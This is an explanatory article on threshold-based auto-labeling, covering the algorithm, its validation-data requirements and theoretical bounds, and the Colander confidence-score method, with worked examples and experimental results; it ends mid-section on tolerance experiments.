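# Frederic Sala and colleagues on threshold-based auto-labeling: when machine-made labels can be trusted

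## How does threshold-based auto-labeling work, and how can a poor model give good labels?

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of what they show. These answers are called labels, and having people supply them is slow and expensive. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labeled pictures, took years of human effort. Auto-labeling reduces this work. People label a small part of a dataset, a model learns from that part, and the model's predictions then serve as labels for other items. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. In threshold-based auto-labeling (TBAL), the model labels only the items on which its confidence passes a threshold, and a separate set of human-labeled items is used to set that threshold.

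A group based mostly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison produced the first theoretical analysis of the method. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022), Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues studied how far one can rely on the resulting labels and how much human checking that takes. The paper appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In a 2024 sequel at the same conference, *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues proposed better confidence scores. Harit Vishwakarma, the first author of both papers, did a doctorate at Wisconsin between 2019 and 2025 under Frederic Sala and Ramya Korlakai Vinayak, who co-authored both. Sala leads a machine learning lab at Wisconsin and has a research leadership role at the company Snorkel AI.

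Vishwakarma and colleagues worried mainly that datasets outlive models. ImageNet was still a standard benchmark fifteen years after its creation, long after its early models had gone out of use. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, every model later trained on it learns from those errors, whereas a model with a 5% error rate does harm only until it is replaced. Companies were already selling auto-labeling, but the researchers found little public information on how the commercial systems worked. They modelled their algorithm on one of these, Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. They also stress that they did not invent TBAL and that they study it without recommending it over the alternatives.

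As of August 2026, AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes the whole auto-labeling loop in Amazon's Ground Truth. Ground Truth reserves 10% of the data for validation if a dataset has more than 5,000 items, and 20% if it is smaller. For image and text classification, it looks for a confidence level that corresponds to at least 95% accuracy, measured as agreement with the labels human workers would have given. Customers cannot change the 95% figure. AWS does not explain how it finds the confidence level or report how often finished jobs met the target, so an outsider cannot judge how reliable the labels are from the documentation alone.

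According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, SageMaker Ground Truth was closed to new customers from 30 July 2026, though existing customers could keep using it. One of its three sources of human labelers was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that Amazon scheduled to close permanently on 30 September 2026.

### The terms

The *pool* is the set of unlabeled items to be labeled. *Validation data* are items drawn at random from the same source and labeled by people, used to estimate how often the model is wrong. A *confidence function* scores how likely each of the model's predictions is to be right. If the model is a straight line that separates two classes, a natural score is a point's distance from the line, since points close to the line could easily have fallen on the other side. For a neural network, the usual choice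 is the softmax output, which has one number per possible class, adding up to one.

Two quantities measure the result. If the pool has N items and the model labels N_a of them, then

- *auto-labeling error* = (wrong machine labels) / N_a
- *coverage* = N_a / N

Coverage is the fraction of the whole pool that the model labels, while the auto-labeling error is the fraction of those labels that are wrong. Suppose the pool has 10,000 items and the model labels 6,000 of them, 120 incorrectly. Coverage is 60% and the auto-labeling error is 2%, because the 4,000 unlabeled items don't count toward the error. The user sets an *error tolerance*, ε, and the goal is to get as much coverage as possible while keeping the error at or below ε. Either part of this goal would be trivial alone, since a model could avoid all mistakes by labeling nothing or reach full coverage by labeling everything.

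Throughout the analysis, human labels count as correct.

### One round, step by step

The algorithm in the 2023 paper runs in rounds. It begins with a validation set and a small random batch of human-labeled training items, and then does the following.

1. Train a model on all the human-labeled training items collected so far.
2. Run the model on the validation items and score each prediction. For each possible threshold, look only at the validation items that score at or above it, and work out what share of them the model got wrong.
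3. Take the lowest threshold at which this estimated error, plus a safety margin for the uncertainty of the estimate, is no more than ε. Skip any threshold with too few validation items above it to give a reliable figure. If no threshold qualifies, label nothing in this round.
4. Give the model's label to every pool item at or above the threshold, and take those items out of the pool.
5. Take the validation items at or above the threshold out of the validation set.
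6. Send people a new batch of pool items on which the model is uncertain, add their labels to the training set, and go back to the start.

The loop ends when the pool is empty or, in the 2024 version, when the budget for human labels runs out. The output is a dataset with both human and machine labels.

The rule takes the lowest acceptable threshold because a lower threshold admits more items, which increases coverage. Machine labels never join the training set, so later models don't learn from earlier labeling mistakes. In the experiments, each batch for humans to label is drawn at random from a larger group of uncertain items, typically twice the batch size. This keeps the training data more varied than taking only the most uncertain items would.

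Step 5 removes validation items, even though people had to label them, because the validation set can only estimate the error on the pool if it resembles the pool. After a round of labeling, the items on which the model was confident are gone from the pool, and the remaining ones are harder. Suppose the old validation items stayed in. In the next round, a candidate threshold might admit 400 easy validation items, 4 of them wrong, and 100 hard ones, 20 of them wrong. The estimated error would be 24 out of 500, or 4.8%, which passes a 5% tolerance. But the pool no longer contains any of the easy items, so the error on the items the model would actually label is 20%.

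### Three thresholds

This example uses invented numbers to show how a threshold is chosen. Suppose there are 1,000 validation items and the tolerance is 5%, as there would be in a Ground Truth job on 10,000 photographs. The model's results on the validation items are as follows.

| Threshold | Validation items above it | Wrong | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 20 | 4% |
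| 0.7 | 700 | 49 | 7% |

At 0.7 the error is too high. It is acceptable at both 0.8 and 0.9, so the threshold is the lower of the two, 0.8. Half of the validation items score above 0.8, and since they are a random sample, about half of the pool should too. In a pool of 10,000, the model would label roughly 5,000 items and get about 200 wrong. This calculation leaves out the safety margin, which would raise the threshold to 0.9 if it were large enough.

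The method only requires that the model's mistakes fall mostly among low-scoring items, so the model in this example can be poor overall. Suppose it gets half of the 300 lowest-scoring items wrong. It then makes 199 mistakes in 1,000, an error rate of about 20%, which is too high to label the whole pool at a 5% tolerance. It can still label half the pool at an estimated error rate of 4%.

The tolerance applies to the average error, though. The model got 17 of the 200 validation items between 0.8 and 0.9 wrong, or 8.5%. These items get machine labels only because the very reliable ones above 0.9 bring the average down. Someone who later uses the dataset and cares about the borderline cases will find a higher error rate than the user specified.

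AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* describes an older demonstration of the loop on real data, in which the task was to draw boxes around birds in 1,000 images. People first labeled 200 images for validation and 200 for training. The first model was confident enough to label only 27 of the remaining 600. People then labeled another 200, which the system had picked as informative. With these added to the training data, the next model was confident enough to label 365, and people labeled the last 8. In total, the models labeled 392 images, and the job cost $189 instead of $260.

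### Two circles and a straight line

The bird model improved until it could label most of the data. The 2023 paper's more surprising claim is that TBAL can succeed with a model that never becomes good. A toy problem illustrates this. The data form two concentric circles, each a separate class with the same number of points. The model can only draw a straight line and assign one class to each side. The error tolerance is 1%.

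No straight line can separate the two circles. A line through their common centre cuts both in half, so whichever class it assigns to a side, half of the points there get the wrong label. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore put the error of the best linear model at 50%. That figure holds for lines through the centre, but a line off to one side can do somewhat better. If the outer circle has twice the radius of the inner one, a line that just touches the inner circle is wrong on a third of the points, which is still far above 1%.

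Yet TBAL labeled nearly all of the points with an error below 1%, averaged over 50 trials. If the model's boundary is a horizontal line through the centre, it predicts "outer" above the line and "inner" below it, and its confidence is the distance from the line. The points farthest above the line are higher than the top of the inner circle, so they are all outer points and the model labels them correctly. As the threshold comes down, the first mistakes appear at the top of the inner circle, so the model's "outer" labels are all correct above that height.

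The farthest points below the line are also outer points, but the model labels them "inner", so its most confident predictions on that side are all wrong. Lowering the threshold only brings the error down towards a half. The slides for the conference talk, *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Sala and colleagues, 2023), go through this search one threshold at a time and also show a usable threshold above the line but none below it.

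This works only because the experiments set a separate threshold for each predicted class. A single threshold for both classes would accept both the correct cap at the top and the incorrect cap at the bottom. The error would be 50%, so the model could not label any points.

The top cap leaves the pool, along with the validation points in the same region. People label some of the remaining points, which produces a new line at a different angle, and another arc of the outer circle is removed on its safe side. If the outer radius is twice the inner one, each cap spans 120 degrees, so three well-placed lines would clear the outer circle. Once only inner points are left, any line that predicts "inner" on one side is right about every point on that side. Two more lines, one for each half, are then enough to label the rest.

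Real training runs will not produce such a tidy sequence, since each line depends on which points people label. But the geometry shows why the method works. The "inner" side of a line can be useless in the first round and reliable later, even though the line itself has not improved, because earlier rounds have removed the points it would have got wrong. A sequence of bad models can therefore trace a boundary that none of them could draw alone, if each labels only the region where validation data show it to be accurate.

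The paper repeats the experiment with four round clusters at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite clusters share a class. The best line misclassifies 25% of those points. TBAL again labels almost all of them, with an error close to 1%.

The effect is weaker on real data, but it still appears. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a linear model labeled 62.9% of the pool with 98% accuracy, although its error rate on test images was 21.4% in the earliest round shown in the paper and still 9.8% in the last. That run used at most 1,600 human labels for training, but it also used 12,000 for validation, which is a lot for a pool of 48,000.

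### How TBAL differs from its neighbours

TBAL borrows from several older techniques. According to both papers, none of them can replace it because they are designed to produce something other than a labeled dataset.

*Active learning* tries to find the best model of a given type with as few human labels as possible, by asking people to label the most informative items. TBAL chooses its batches the same way. But active learning produces a model, and that model will be bad if even the best one of its type is bad. On the circles, labeling everything with the final line gave almost full coverage but an error of around 50%.

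*Selective classification* lets a classifier abstain unless it is likely to be right. The obvious way to label a dataset with it is to find the best model by active learning, then let that model label only the items above a threshold. On the circles, this reduced the error but labeled only about 25% of the points. A single line through the centre can safely label points on only one side, where it can cover at most half of the outer circle, or a quarter of all the points. TBAL in effect repeats selective classification in every round, with a new model and a smaller pool.

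*Self-training* adds a model's own predictions to its training set as if they were real labels. The 2023 comparison did not include it, so in 2024 Vishwakarma and colleagues reran the circles experiment with self-training added. They generated 10,000 points, kept 2,000 for validation, and used logistic regression, which also draws a straight line. The error tolerance was 1%, as before, and they tested budgets of up to 1,000 training labels. Active learning with self-training had a high error when it labeled all the remaining points, and very low coverage when a threshold was used to keep error within the tolerance. TBAL had high coverage and kept its error under 1%. This is to be expected, because extra training data, real or self-made, can help find the best straight line, but even that line separates the circles poorly.

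Circles suit TBAL about as well as any data could, so its advantage there is weak evidence of how it does on other data. The 2024 paper itself says that the advantage holds "at least in some settings". The 2023 paper includes a fairer test that a linear model can solve, with points spread evenly through a 30-dimensional ball, a flat boundary between two classes, and a 1% error tolerance. With only 200 human labels for training, TBAL labeled 95% of the pool, against 59% for active learning followed by selective classification. With 600 labels, both reached 97%, and active learning no longer needed a threshold because its final model could label the entire remaining pool with an error of 0.44%. TBAL's rounds therefore add very little when the model is of the right type and training labels are plentiful. They help when training labels are scarce or the model is of the wrong type, and someone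 with a new dataset often cannot tell in advance whether the model is the right type.

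## How much human-labeled validation data does a guarantee need?

A threshold is only as reliable as the human-labeled sample used to set it. If the model gets 20 of 500 validation items wrong, its measured error is 4%, but another random 500 might have contained 15 mistakes or 27. The error on the unchecked pool could therefore exceed the tolerance even if the measured error does not. More validation data narrows the gap between the two errors, but people have to label all of it. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this need for validation data the hidden downside of TBAL and warn that it may be prohibitive.

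### The safety margin

The safety margin allows for an unlucky sample. In the earlier example, with 1,000 validation items and a 5% tolerance, the measured error was 4% on the 500 items above 0.8 and 1% on the 300 above 0.9.

The usual measure of sampling uncertainty is the standard error, √(z(1−z)/n), where z is the measured error and n is the number of checked items above the threshold. Multiplying the standard error by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% margin. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error would exceed the measured error plus this margin in about 5% of samples.

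At a threshold of 0.8, the margin is 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 1.4 percentage points. Adding it to the 4% error gives a total of 5.4%, which is too high, so the threshold goes back up to 0.9, where the total is 1.9%. In a pool of 10,000, the model now labels about 3,000 items instead of 5,000. With 2,000 checked items above 0.8 and the same 4% error, the margin would be 0.7 points and the total 4.7%, so 0.8 would pass.

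The threshold would just pass with about 1,040 checked items above it, which requires about 2,080 validation items in all. Roughly 1,080 extra human labels would then yield a modest 2,000 extra machine labels in a pool of 10,000, but 200,000 in a pool of a million. The number of validation labels needed depends on the tolerance and hardly at all on the size of the pool, so TBAL makes most sense for very large datasets.

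### What the theorem guarantees

The 95% figure assumes a single threshold, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. TBAL tries many thresholds and takes the lowest one that passes, then repeats this in the next round with a new model. The more thresholds it tries, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck.

Theorem 3.2, the main result of the 2023 paper, takes this into account. In simplified form, it is

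auto-labeling error ≤ measured error + A/√(validation items) + B/√(machine-labeled items)

The measured error is an average over the rounds, weighted by how many items the model labels in each. It is at most ε, because the algorithm rejects any threshold with a measured error above that. The A term covers the difference between the error measured on the validation sample and the model's true error rate on the kind of items it labels. The B term accounts for the machine-labeled items also being a finite sample, on which the model may make more mistakes than its true error rate would suggest.

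The proof is in the appendix to an extended version of the paper, which began as *Good Data from Bad Models* (2022), by Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues. For a single round, it gives

error ≤ measured error + (4/p₀)(R(n_v) + R(n_a)) + (2/p₀)(√(ln(8k/δ)/n_v) + √(ln(8k/δ)/n_a))

Here n_v is the number of validation items at the start of the round, n_a is the number of items the model labels in that round, and k is the number of rounds. The user chooses δ, the probability with which the guarantee may fail. p₀ is the smallest share of the remaining data that any round's threshold admits. If a threshold admits only a tenth of the data, p₀ is 0.1 and the extra terms are ten times as large as they would be at p₀ = 1, because few validation items fall in the region it admits.

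R is the *Rademacher complexity*, which accounts for choosing among many models and thresholds. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each validation item, then searches all the available combinations of model and threshold for the one whose results best match the tosses. Any match is luck, and the Rademacher complexity is the average size of the best match. A very flexible type of model can match almost any sequence of tosses, so a good result on the validation data is weaker evidence that it is accurate. In the theorem, R is the sum of two such quantities, one for the model's mistakes and one for which items pass the threshold.

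R falls as the number of items, n, grows. For linear models in d dimensions, it is roughly √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This favours simple models, and Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that a simple model may be better for labeling even if it cannot represent the correct boundary. Users can then train a richer model on the finished dataset.

### From a tolerance to a number of labels

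The A term shrinks with the square root of the number of validation items, so keeping it near a tolerance ε takes on the order of 1/ε² items, and halving the tolerance quadruples the number needed. Ignoring constants, a 5% tolerance takes 400 items and a 1% tolerance takes 10,000.

The requirement applies to every round. Each round uses up part of the validation set, so the initial set must be large enough to leave a useful sample for later rounds. If each class has its own threshold, each class also needs enough validation items.

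The constants are too large for the formula to be useful in planning. Vishwakarma and colleagues give the bound for linear models in Corollary 3.4. With 30 dimensions, 2,000 validation items, one round and a 5% chance of failure, the validation term alone is 2.25, even if the threshold admits every item. A term that size allows the true error to exceed the measured error by 225 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 0.01, or one percentage point, would take more than 300 million validation items.

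The bound is this loose largely because it is so general. It makes no assumptions about the data, the type of model or the confidence function, so it has to hold in the worst case. It also has to hold for every combination of model and threshold at once, although the algorithm uses only a few of them. Vishwakarma and colleagues simplify the proof by replacing the measured error with 1 in two places where it would normally be a few percent, and the published theorem has larger constants than the proof requires. The useful part of the bound is the rate at which the uncertainty falls.

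### Is so much validation data really necessary?

A loose upper bound might just mean that the analysis is crude. Lemma 3.3 addresses this from the other side. It considers a fixed model and threshold, and supposes that the number of validation items is below

12σ² ln(4c₂)/ε²

The true error then exceeds the measured error by more than ε with probability at least 1/4. For example, if ε and the measured error are both 1%, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error is above 2%. The constant c₂ comes from an older probability theorem and has no stated value, so the lemma shows how the requirement scales but not how many items are needed.

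The factor σ² is a lower limit on the variance of the outcome for each item. If the model is wrong on a share p of the items, the variance is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when half the predictions are wrong but only about 0.01 when 1% are. Estimating the error rate takes fewer labeled items when the variance is lower. By the ordinary sampling formula, estimating it to within one percentage point at one-sided 95% confidence takes about 6,800 items when the rate is near 50% and about 270 when it is near 1%.

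Vishwakarma and colleagues describe the 1/ε² requirement as optimal up to logarithmic factors. This holds if the variance stays fixed as the tolerance gets tighter. But when the model's error in the labeled region is itself close to ε, the variance is also about ε, and the lemma requires only on the order of 1/ε items. A 1% tolerance would then require fewer than 10,000 items, but still a few hundred. Showing at 95% confidence that the error is below 1% takes 299 checked items above the threshold, even if the model makes no mistakes on the validation data.

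### Three datasets

The experiments varied the number of validation items while keeping the limit on human-labeled training items fixed. Vishwakarma and colleagues ran each setting ten times, with and without a safety margin, on three datasets:

- Unit-Ball is the 30-dimensional artificial problem from the previous section. The pool has 16,000 points, the tolerance is 1%, and people label at most 500 training items.
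- IMDB consists of film reviews to be sorted into positive and negative. The coverage figures imply a pool of 20,000. The tolerance is 5%, again with at most 500 training labels.
- Tiny-ImageNet consists of small pictures in 200 classes, with an implied pool of 100,000. The tolerance is 10%, with at most 10,000 training labels.

The table shows the results with the most validation data. The last column gives the total number of validation and training labels, assuming each run used all the training labels it was allowed.

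| Dataset and tolerance | Validation items | Margin | Error | Coverage | Human labels per 100 machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-Ball, 1% | 2,000 | No | 1.28% | 97.2% | 16 |
| Unit-Ball, 1% | 2,000 | Yes | 0.54% | 97.2% | 16 |
| IMDB, 5% | 1,000 | No | 4.67% | 92.9% | 8 |
| IMDB, 5% | 1,000 | Yes | 1.64% | 70.3% | 11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 10,000 | No | 13.4% | 43.8% | 46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 10,000 | Yes | 9.0% | 32.2% | 62 |

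On Unit-Ball with only 100 validation items, the average error was 3.10%, three times the tolerance. It fell steadily as the validation set grew, but without a margin it was still above the tolerance at 2,000 items. This is to be expected, because the rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, and the error measured at that threshold is often lower than the true error by chance. With a margin, the error was within the tolerance at 1,200 items or more, and coverage barely fell.

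Coverage also varies a lot between runs when validation data are scarce, as Vishwakarma and colleagues stress in their slides. On Unit-Ball, its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points with 100 validation items and half a point with 2,000.

Active learning followed by selective classification did better on this dataset. Without a margin and with 2,000 validation items, it had an error of 0.71% and covered 98.2% of the pool. With only 100, its error was 0.68% and its coverage was 97.0%, while TBAL covered 71.4% with a much higher error. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. TBAL begins labeling in the first rounds, when the model is weak and a poor threshold does the most harm. The alternative labels only at the end, after 500 training labels have produced a model that is nearly perfect on this problem.

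On IMDB, TBAL stayed within the 5% tolerance without the margin, even with 200 validation items. Adding the margin lowered coverage by more than 22 points, so people would have to label about 4,500 more reviews. TBAL's repeated rounds didn't help much either. With the margin and 1,000 validation items, a model trained on randomly chosen reviews and applied once, with a threshold, covered 73.0% of the pool with 1.93% error.

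TBAL needs a lot of validation data on Tiny-ImageNet. With 4,000 validation items, its coverage was less than 1%. The dataset has 200 classes, so that is only about 20 items per class, too few to support a separate threshold for each. This result is better evidence than the zero coverage reported with 2,000 items, because those runs may have failed. Plain active learning also has zero coverage in that row, though it uses no threshold and covered 95% in every other row.

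Without a margin, TBAL exceeded the error tolerance even with 10,000 validation items. With a margin, it met the 10% target, but it used 20,000 human labels to produce only about 32,000 machine labels and left nearly 58,000 pictures unlabeled. It still covered more than active learning with selective classification, which covered 22.0% under the same conditions, with a lower error of 6.9%.

### A margin that does not shrink

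Some of the coverage lost in these experiments may be due to how the researchers calculated the margin. In their 2024 sequel, Vishwakarma and colleagues add 0.25 times what they call the standard deviation to the estimated error. The printed formula for this margin, C₁√(z(1−z)), doesn't include the sample size, so unlike a standard error, the margin doesn't shrink as the sample grows. At a measured error of 4%, it adds 4.9 percentage points whether people have checked 500 items or 500,000.

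Such a margin amounts to a stricter tolerance. With C₁ at 0.25, if a user asks for at most 5% error, the rule rejects any threshold with a measured error above about 1.7%. If the user asks for 10%, the limit is about 4.7%. More validation data make the error estimate more precise but never loosen the rule, so they don't restore the lost coverage.

The 2023 experiments probably used the fixed margin too, though the paper is less clear. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe the margin as based on the standard deviation of the estimated error, which in the usual sense would shrink as the sample grows. But the appendix also sets C₁ to 0.25, and a quarter of a true standard error would be only about a quarter of a percentage point on IMDB with 1,000 validation items. The actual margin cut the error from 4.67% to 1.64%, close to the 1.7% limit that the fixed formula implies. Coverage with the margin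 also barely rose with more data, from 68.2% at 200 validation items to 70.3% at 1,000.

If so, the results overstate how much coverage a safety margin has to give up. With 450 checked reviews per class above the threshold, a 95% margin that shrinks as the sample grows would allow a measured error of about 3.5%, twice what the fixed margin allows. The published tables aren't enough to work out how much coverage this would recover, because that depends on how the model's mistakes are spread over the scores.

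The formula has the opposite fault when data are scarce. On Unit-Ball with 100 validation items, the results are identical with and without the margin. Each class has only about 50 checked items, so a single mistake puts the measured error at 2% or more, above the tolerance. Only thresholds with no observed mistakes can pass, and when the measured error is zero, so is the margin. Yet a model that makes no mistakes on 50 items could easily have a true error of 5%. An ordinary standard error has the same problem, but an exact binomial confidence limit avoids it.

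### Does the first round label half the pool?

The theorem also has a part about coverage, but one claim the paper bases on it does not hold. Corollary 3.4 applies to data like Unit-Ball, but in any number of dimensions d, with distance from the model's boundary as the confidence score. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that the first-round threshold is at most 1/2, and that TBAL is therefore guaranteed to label at least half of the pool right after that round.

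But their lower bound on coverage is 1 − t√(4d/π) minus a term for sampling error, where t is the lowest threshold in any round and d is the number of dimensions. For t = 1/2 and d = 30, the bound is about −2.1 even before subtracting sampling error, so it guarantees nothing. With the same t in two dimensions, it guarantees at most about 20% coverage. The appendix by Vishwakarma and colleagues proves this bound but gives no separate argument for the claim about half the pool.

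The geometry also rules out an easy fix, because most points in a 30-dimensional ball lie close to any flat boundary through the centre. Only about 0.3% are at a distance of 1/2 or more. For the bound to guarantee coverage of half the pool, the threshold would have to be below about 0.08, even ignoring the sampling term. TBAL still covered about 97% of the pool in the Unit-Ball experiment, but the bound does not guarantee that result.

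### Spending fewer labels on checking

Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that, like TBAL, active learning requires validation data if someone wants to verify the final model. Better confidence scores can raise coverage for a given validation set, but people still have to check enough items to estimate the error.

The researchers mention *active testing*, a technique from 2021, as a possible solution, but they did not try it. It selects the test items that should reveal most about the model's error, rather than drawing them at random, and then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection. For TBAL, it would have to give reliable estimates at many thresholds at once, and the items that are most informative about one threshold may be of little use for another.

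## Which confidence scores make the method work?

Threshold-based auto-labeling works only if the model's mistakes get low confidence scores. In 2024, Vishwakarma and colleagues showed that the usual scores do a poor job of separating mistakes from correct predictions, and proposed a way to learn better ones.

### Softmax and overconfidence

A neural network computes one raw output per class. To turn these outputs into softmax scores, it raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence score of 93.6%.

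Neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high scores to wrong predictions as well as right ones. One cause is that training reduces a penalty that gets smaller as the score of the right answer rises. Once the network gets every training item right, scaling up all its outputs reduces the penalty further. Doubling outputs of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 changes no prediction but raises the top score to 99.7%. The problem is worse in TBAL because the network has few labels to learn from, so it can fit them all and still make many mistakes on new items.

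Vishwakarma and colleagues demonstrate this with one round of TBAL on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained a network on 4,000 labeled pictures until it made no mistakes on them, and used another 1,000 for validation. The network classified about 55% of new pictures correctly. With softmax scores and a 5% error tolerance, TBAL labeled only 2.9% of the pool, and about 10% of those labels were wrong.

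Part of that excess error probably comes from the small number of validation items above the thresholds. If about 2.9% of the 1,000 items scored that high, there were roughly three per class, far too few to estimate an error rate. Poor confidence scores therefore reduce coverage and also leave few validation items for checking the labels that remain.

### Why calibration is the wrong target

The standard remedy for overconfidence is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that predictions scored 80% are right about 80% of the time. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by one number, chosen with held-out labeled items. Dividing raw outputs of 8, 2 and 0 by two lowers the top score from 99.7% to 93.6%.

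In the CIFAR-10 test, temperature scaling raised coverage only to 4.9%, and the error rose to 14%. With two classes, it could not have helped. Dividing every output by the same number lowers the scores but keeps the items in the same order, so lowering the threshold to match selects the same items. With ten classes the order can change, but nothing in temperature scaling moves the wrong predictions to the bottom.

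Calibration has a different goal from TBAL. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 55%. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for TBAL, because any threshold accepts either every prediction or none. If the model instead scored every right prediction 30% and every wrong one 20%, the scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 25% would label 55% of the pool without a mistake. TBAL doesn't need the scores to be probabilities, because it sets the threshold by counting mistakes on validation data.

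The ideal confidence score would be each prediction's exact chance of being right. Calibration only requires a score to match the average accuracy of the predictions that share it, so predictions with the same score can include both safe ones and ones that are very likely to be wrong.

In the same test, the researchers' own method, Colander, learned its scores from only 500 labeled pictures and covered 50% of the pool with 3.4% error. Out of every 1,000 pictures, it accepted about 483 of the 550 right predictions and 17 of the 450 wrong ones.

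### How Colander learns a score

Colander starts from the goal of TBAL itself. Given a trained classifier, it looks for a confidence function g and thresholds t, one per class, that

maximise coverage(g, t), subject to error(g, t) ≤ ε

Coverage is the probability that a new item scores at or above the threshold for its predicted class. Error is the probability that the prediction for such an item is wrong. The true probabilities are unknown, so Colander estimates them by counting validation items.

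Counts are hard to optimise, though. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that improves the result. A tiny change in a score usually moves no item across its threshold, so the counts stay the same and give no direction. Colander therefore replaces each yes-or-no count with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(score − threshold)))

An item exactly at its threshold counts as 0.5. If α is 50, an item 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.993 and an item 0.1 below it as 0.007, so the total is close to the real count. A smaller α makes the curve smoother but the approximation worse. With n validation items, the smooth versions of the two quantities are

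- soft coverage = (sum of s over all items) / n
- soft error = (sum of s over wrongly predicted items) / (sum of s over all items)

The last step replaces the limit on error with a penalty, which leaves a single quantity to minimise:

−soft coverage + λ × soft error

The number λ sets how much coverage is worth giving up to avoid error. Suppose one confidence function gives 50% coverage with 3% error and another gives 60% with 10%. The total for each is λ times error minus coverage, and lower is better. If λ is 1, the totals are −0.47 and −0.50, so the second function is better. If λ is 10, they are −0.20 and +0.40, so the first is better. The formula no longer includes the tolerance ε, but users still take it into account when they choose λ and set the final thresholds.

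Colander's confidence function is a two-layer neural network. Its input is the classifier's last two layers, which are the internal features and the raw class outputs computed from them. Colander changes the confidence scores but not the classifier's predictions.

Colander gets most of its benefit without the internal features. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a training method called Squentropy, it covered 76.5% of the pool using the raw outputs alone and 79.0% when it also used the internal features. Temperature scaling, which applies a single scaling factor to the same raw outputs, covered 28.2%. The raw outputs contained most of the information needed to separate right from wrong predictions, but temperature scaling could not extract it.

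### Why the thresholds are set twice

The minimisation produces both a confidence function and thresholds, but Vishwakarma and colleagues discard the thresholds. Before learning starts, they randomly split the validation data into two parts. Colander learns the confidence function on one part, and the usual TBAL procedure, including its safety margin, then sets new thresholds on the other.

They do this because the learned thresholds solve an approximate problem that replaces a firm limit with a penalty. The confidence function was also fitted to the items it learned from, so its error on them is likely to be lower than its error on new items. On Tiny-ImageNet, the dimensions in the paper imply a confidence network with about 700,000 weights, which can easily fit chance patterns because it learns from only part of 8,000 validation items.

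Every item used for learning leaves one fewer for setting thresholds. When the researchers gave a larger share to learning, the auto-labeling error rose.

### Results on four datasets

The main experiment compared Colander with plain softmax and five calibration methods. Vishwakarma and colleagues combined each with four ways of training the classifier and ran every combination five times on four datasets, with a 5% tolerance. Two of the datasets, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, also appeared in their earlier work. A third, 20 Newsgroups, consists of online discussion posts on 20 topics. For Tiny-ImageNet and 20 Newsgroups, existing large models first turned each item into a list of numbers, and a small network then classified the lists.

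The table shows average coverage with ordinary training, with the auto-labeling error in brackets.

| Dataset | Pool | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Colander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 85.0% (4.1%) | 94.2% (7.8%) | 95.6% (4.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 14.0% (4.8%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 78.5% (3.0%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9,000 | 48.2% (6.0%) | 60.7% (9.7%) | 80.6% (2.5%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90,000 | 32.6% (11.1%) | 37.4% (16.3%) | 59.2% (1.4%) |

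The researchers report an improvement of "up to 60%", meaning percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share of the pool labeled was 64.5 points higher with Colander than with softmax, or 5.6 times as large. The gain on MNIST is small because the digits are easy to classify and the other scores already work well.

Coverage alone makes the calibration methods look better than they are. With ordinary training, all five had errors above the 5% tolerance on all four datasets, so a user who enforced that limit would get less coverage from them than the table shows. Colander's average error was within the tolerance on every dataset.

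Two of the training methods, CRL and FMFP, are designed to make right predictions score higher than wrong ones, which is what TBAL needs, but they barely helped. With softmax scores on CIFAR-10, both covered about 16% of the pool. CRL learns from the network's mistakes during training, and Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that it helped little because, with so few training labels, the network soon makes no mistakes on them. Colander avoids this problem because it learns from validation items, on which the network still makes many mistakes.

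### One round, and other networks

Better scores in one round change which items remain for the next, so the main results combine the effects of the scores and of repeated rounds. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a single round on CIFAR-10, with all the training items drawn at random at the start. Colander labeled 49.6% of the pool with 2.0% error, while softmax labeled 11.1% with 2.7% error. Most of Colander's advantage was therefore present in the first round.

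In this test, all the scores kept error within the 5% tolerance, even those that exceeded it in the main experiment. The excess error in the main experiment seems to build up over the rounds, some of which rely on a weak early model or on what remains of the validation set.

The threshold procedure printed in the paper may add to the problem. It sets each class's threshold using the validation items that truly belong to that class, but applies it to the items the model predicts to be in that class. Suppose half the items are cats and half are dogs, and a model labels everything "cat". It labels every true cat correctly, so the lowest "cat" threshold passes, and the whole pool is labeled "cat" with 50% error. Grouping the validation items by predicted class would reveal this error. If the researchers' code follows the printed version, the flaw affects every score in the comparison, including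 Colander's.

Colander's lead over softmax also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, a more recent type of image model, softmax covered 2.0% of CIFAR-10 with 14.0% error, while Colander covered 75.6% with 2.6% error. With ResNet18, a standard image network, softmax covered 33.2% with 4.5% error, while Colander covered 78.6% with 2.9% error. Colander's 45-point lead in coverage with ResNet18 is still large, but about 20 points smaller than in the main experiment.

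### When the pool runs out

Vishwakarma and colleagues also varied the tolerance on CIFAR-10, with ordinary training.

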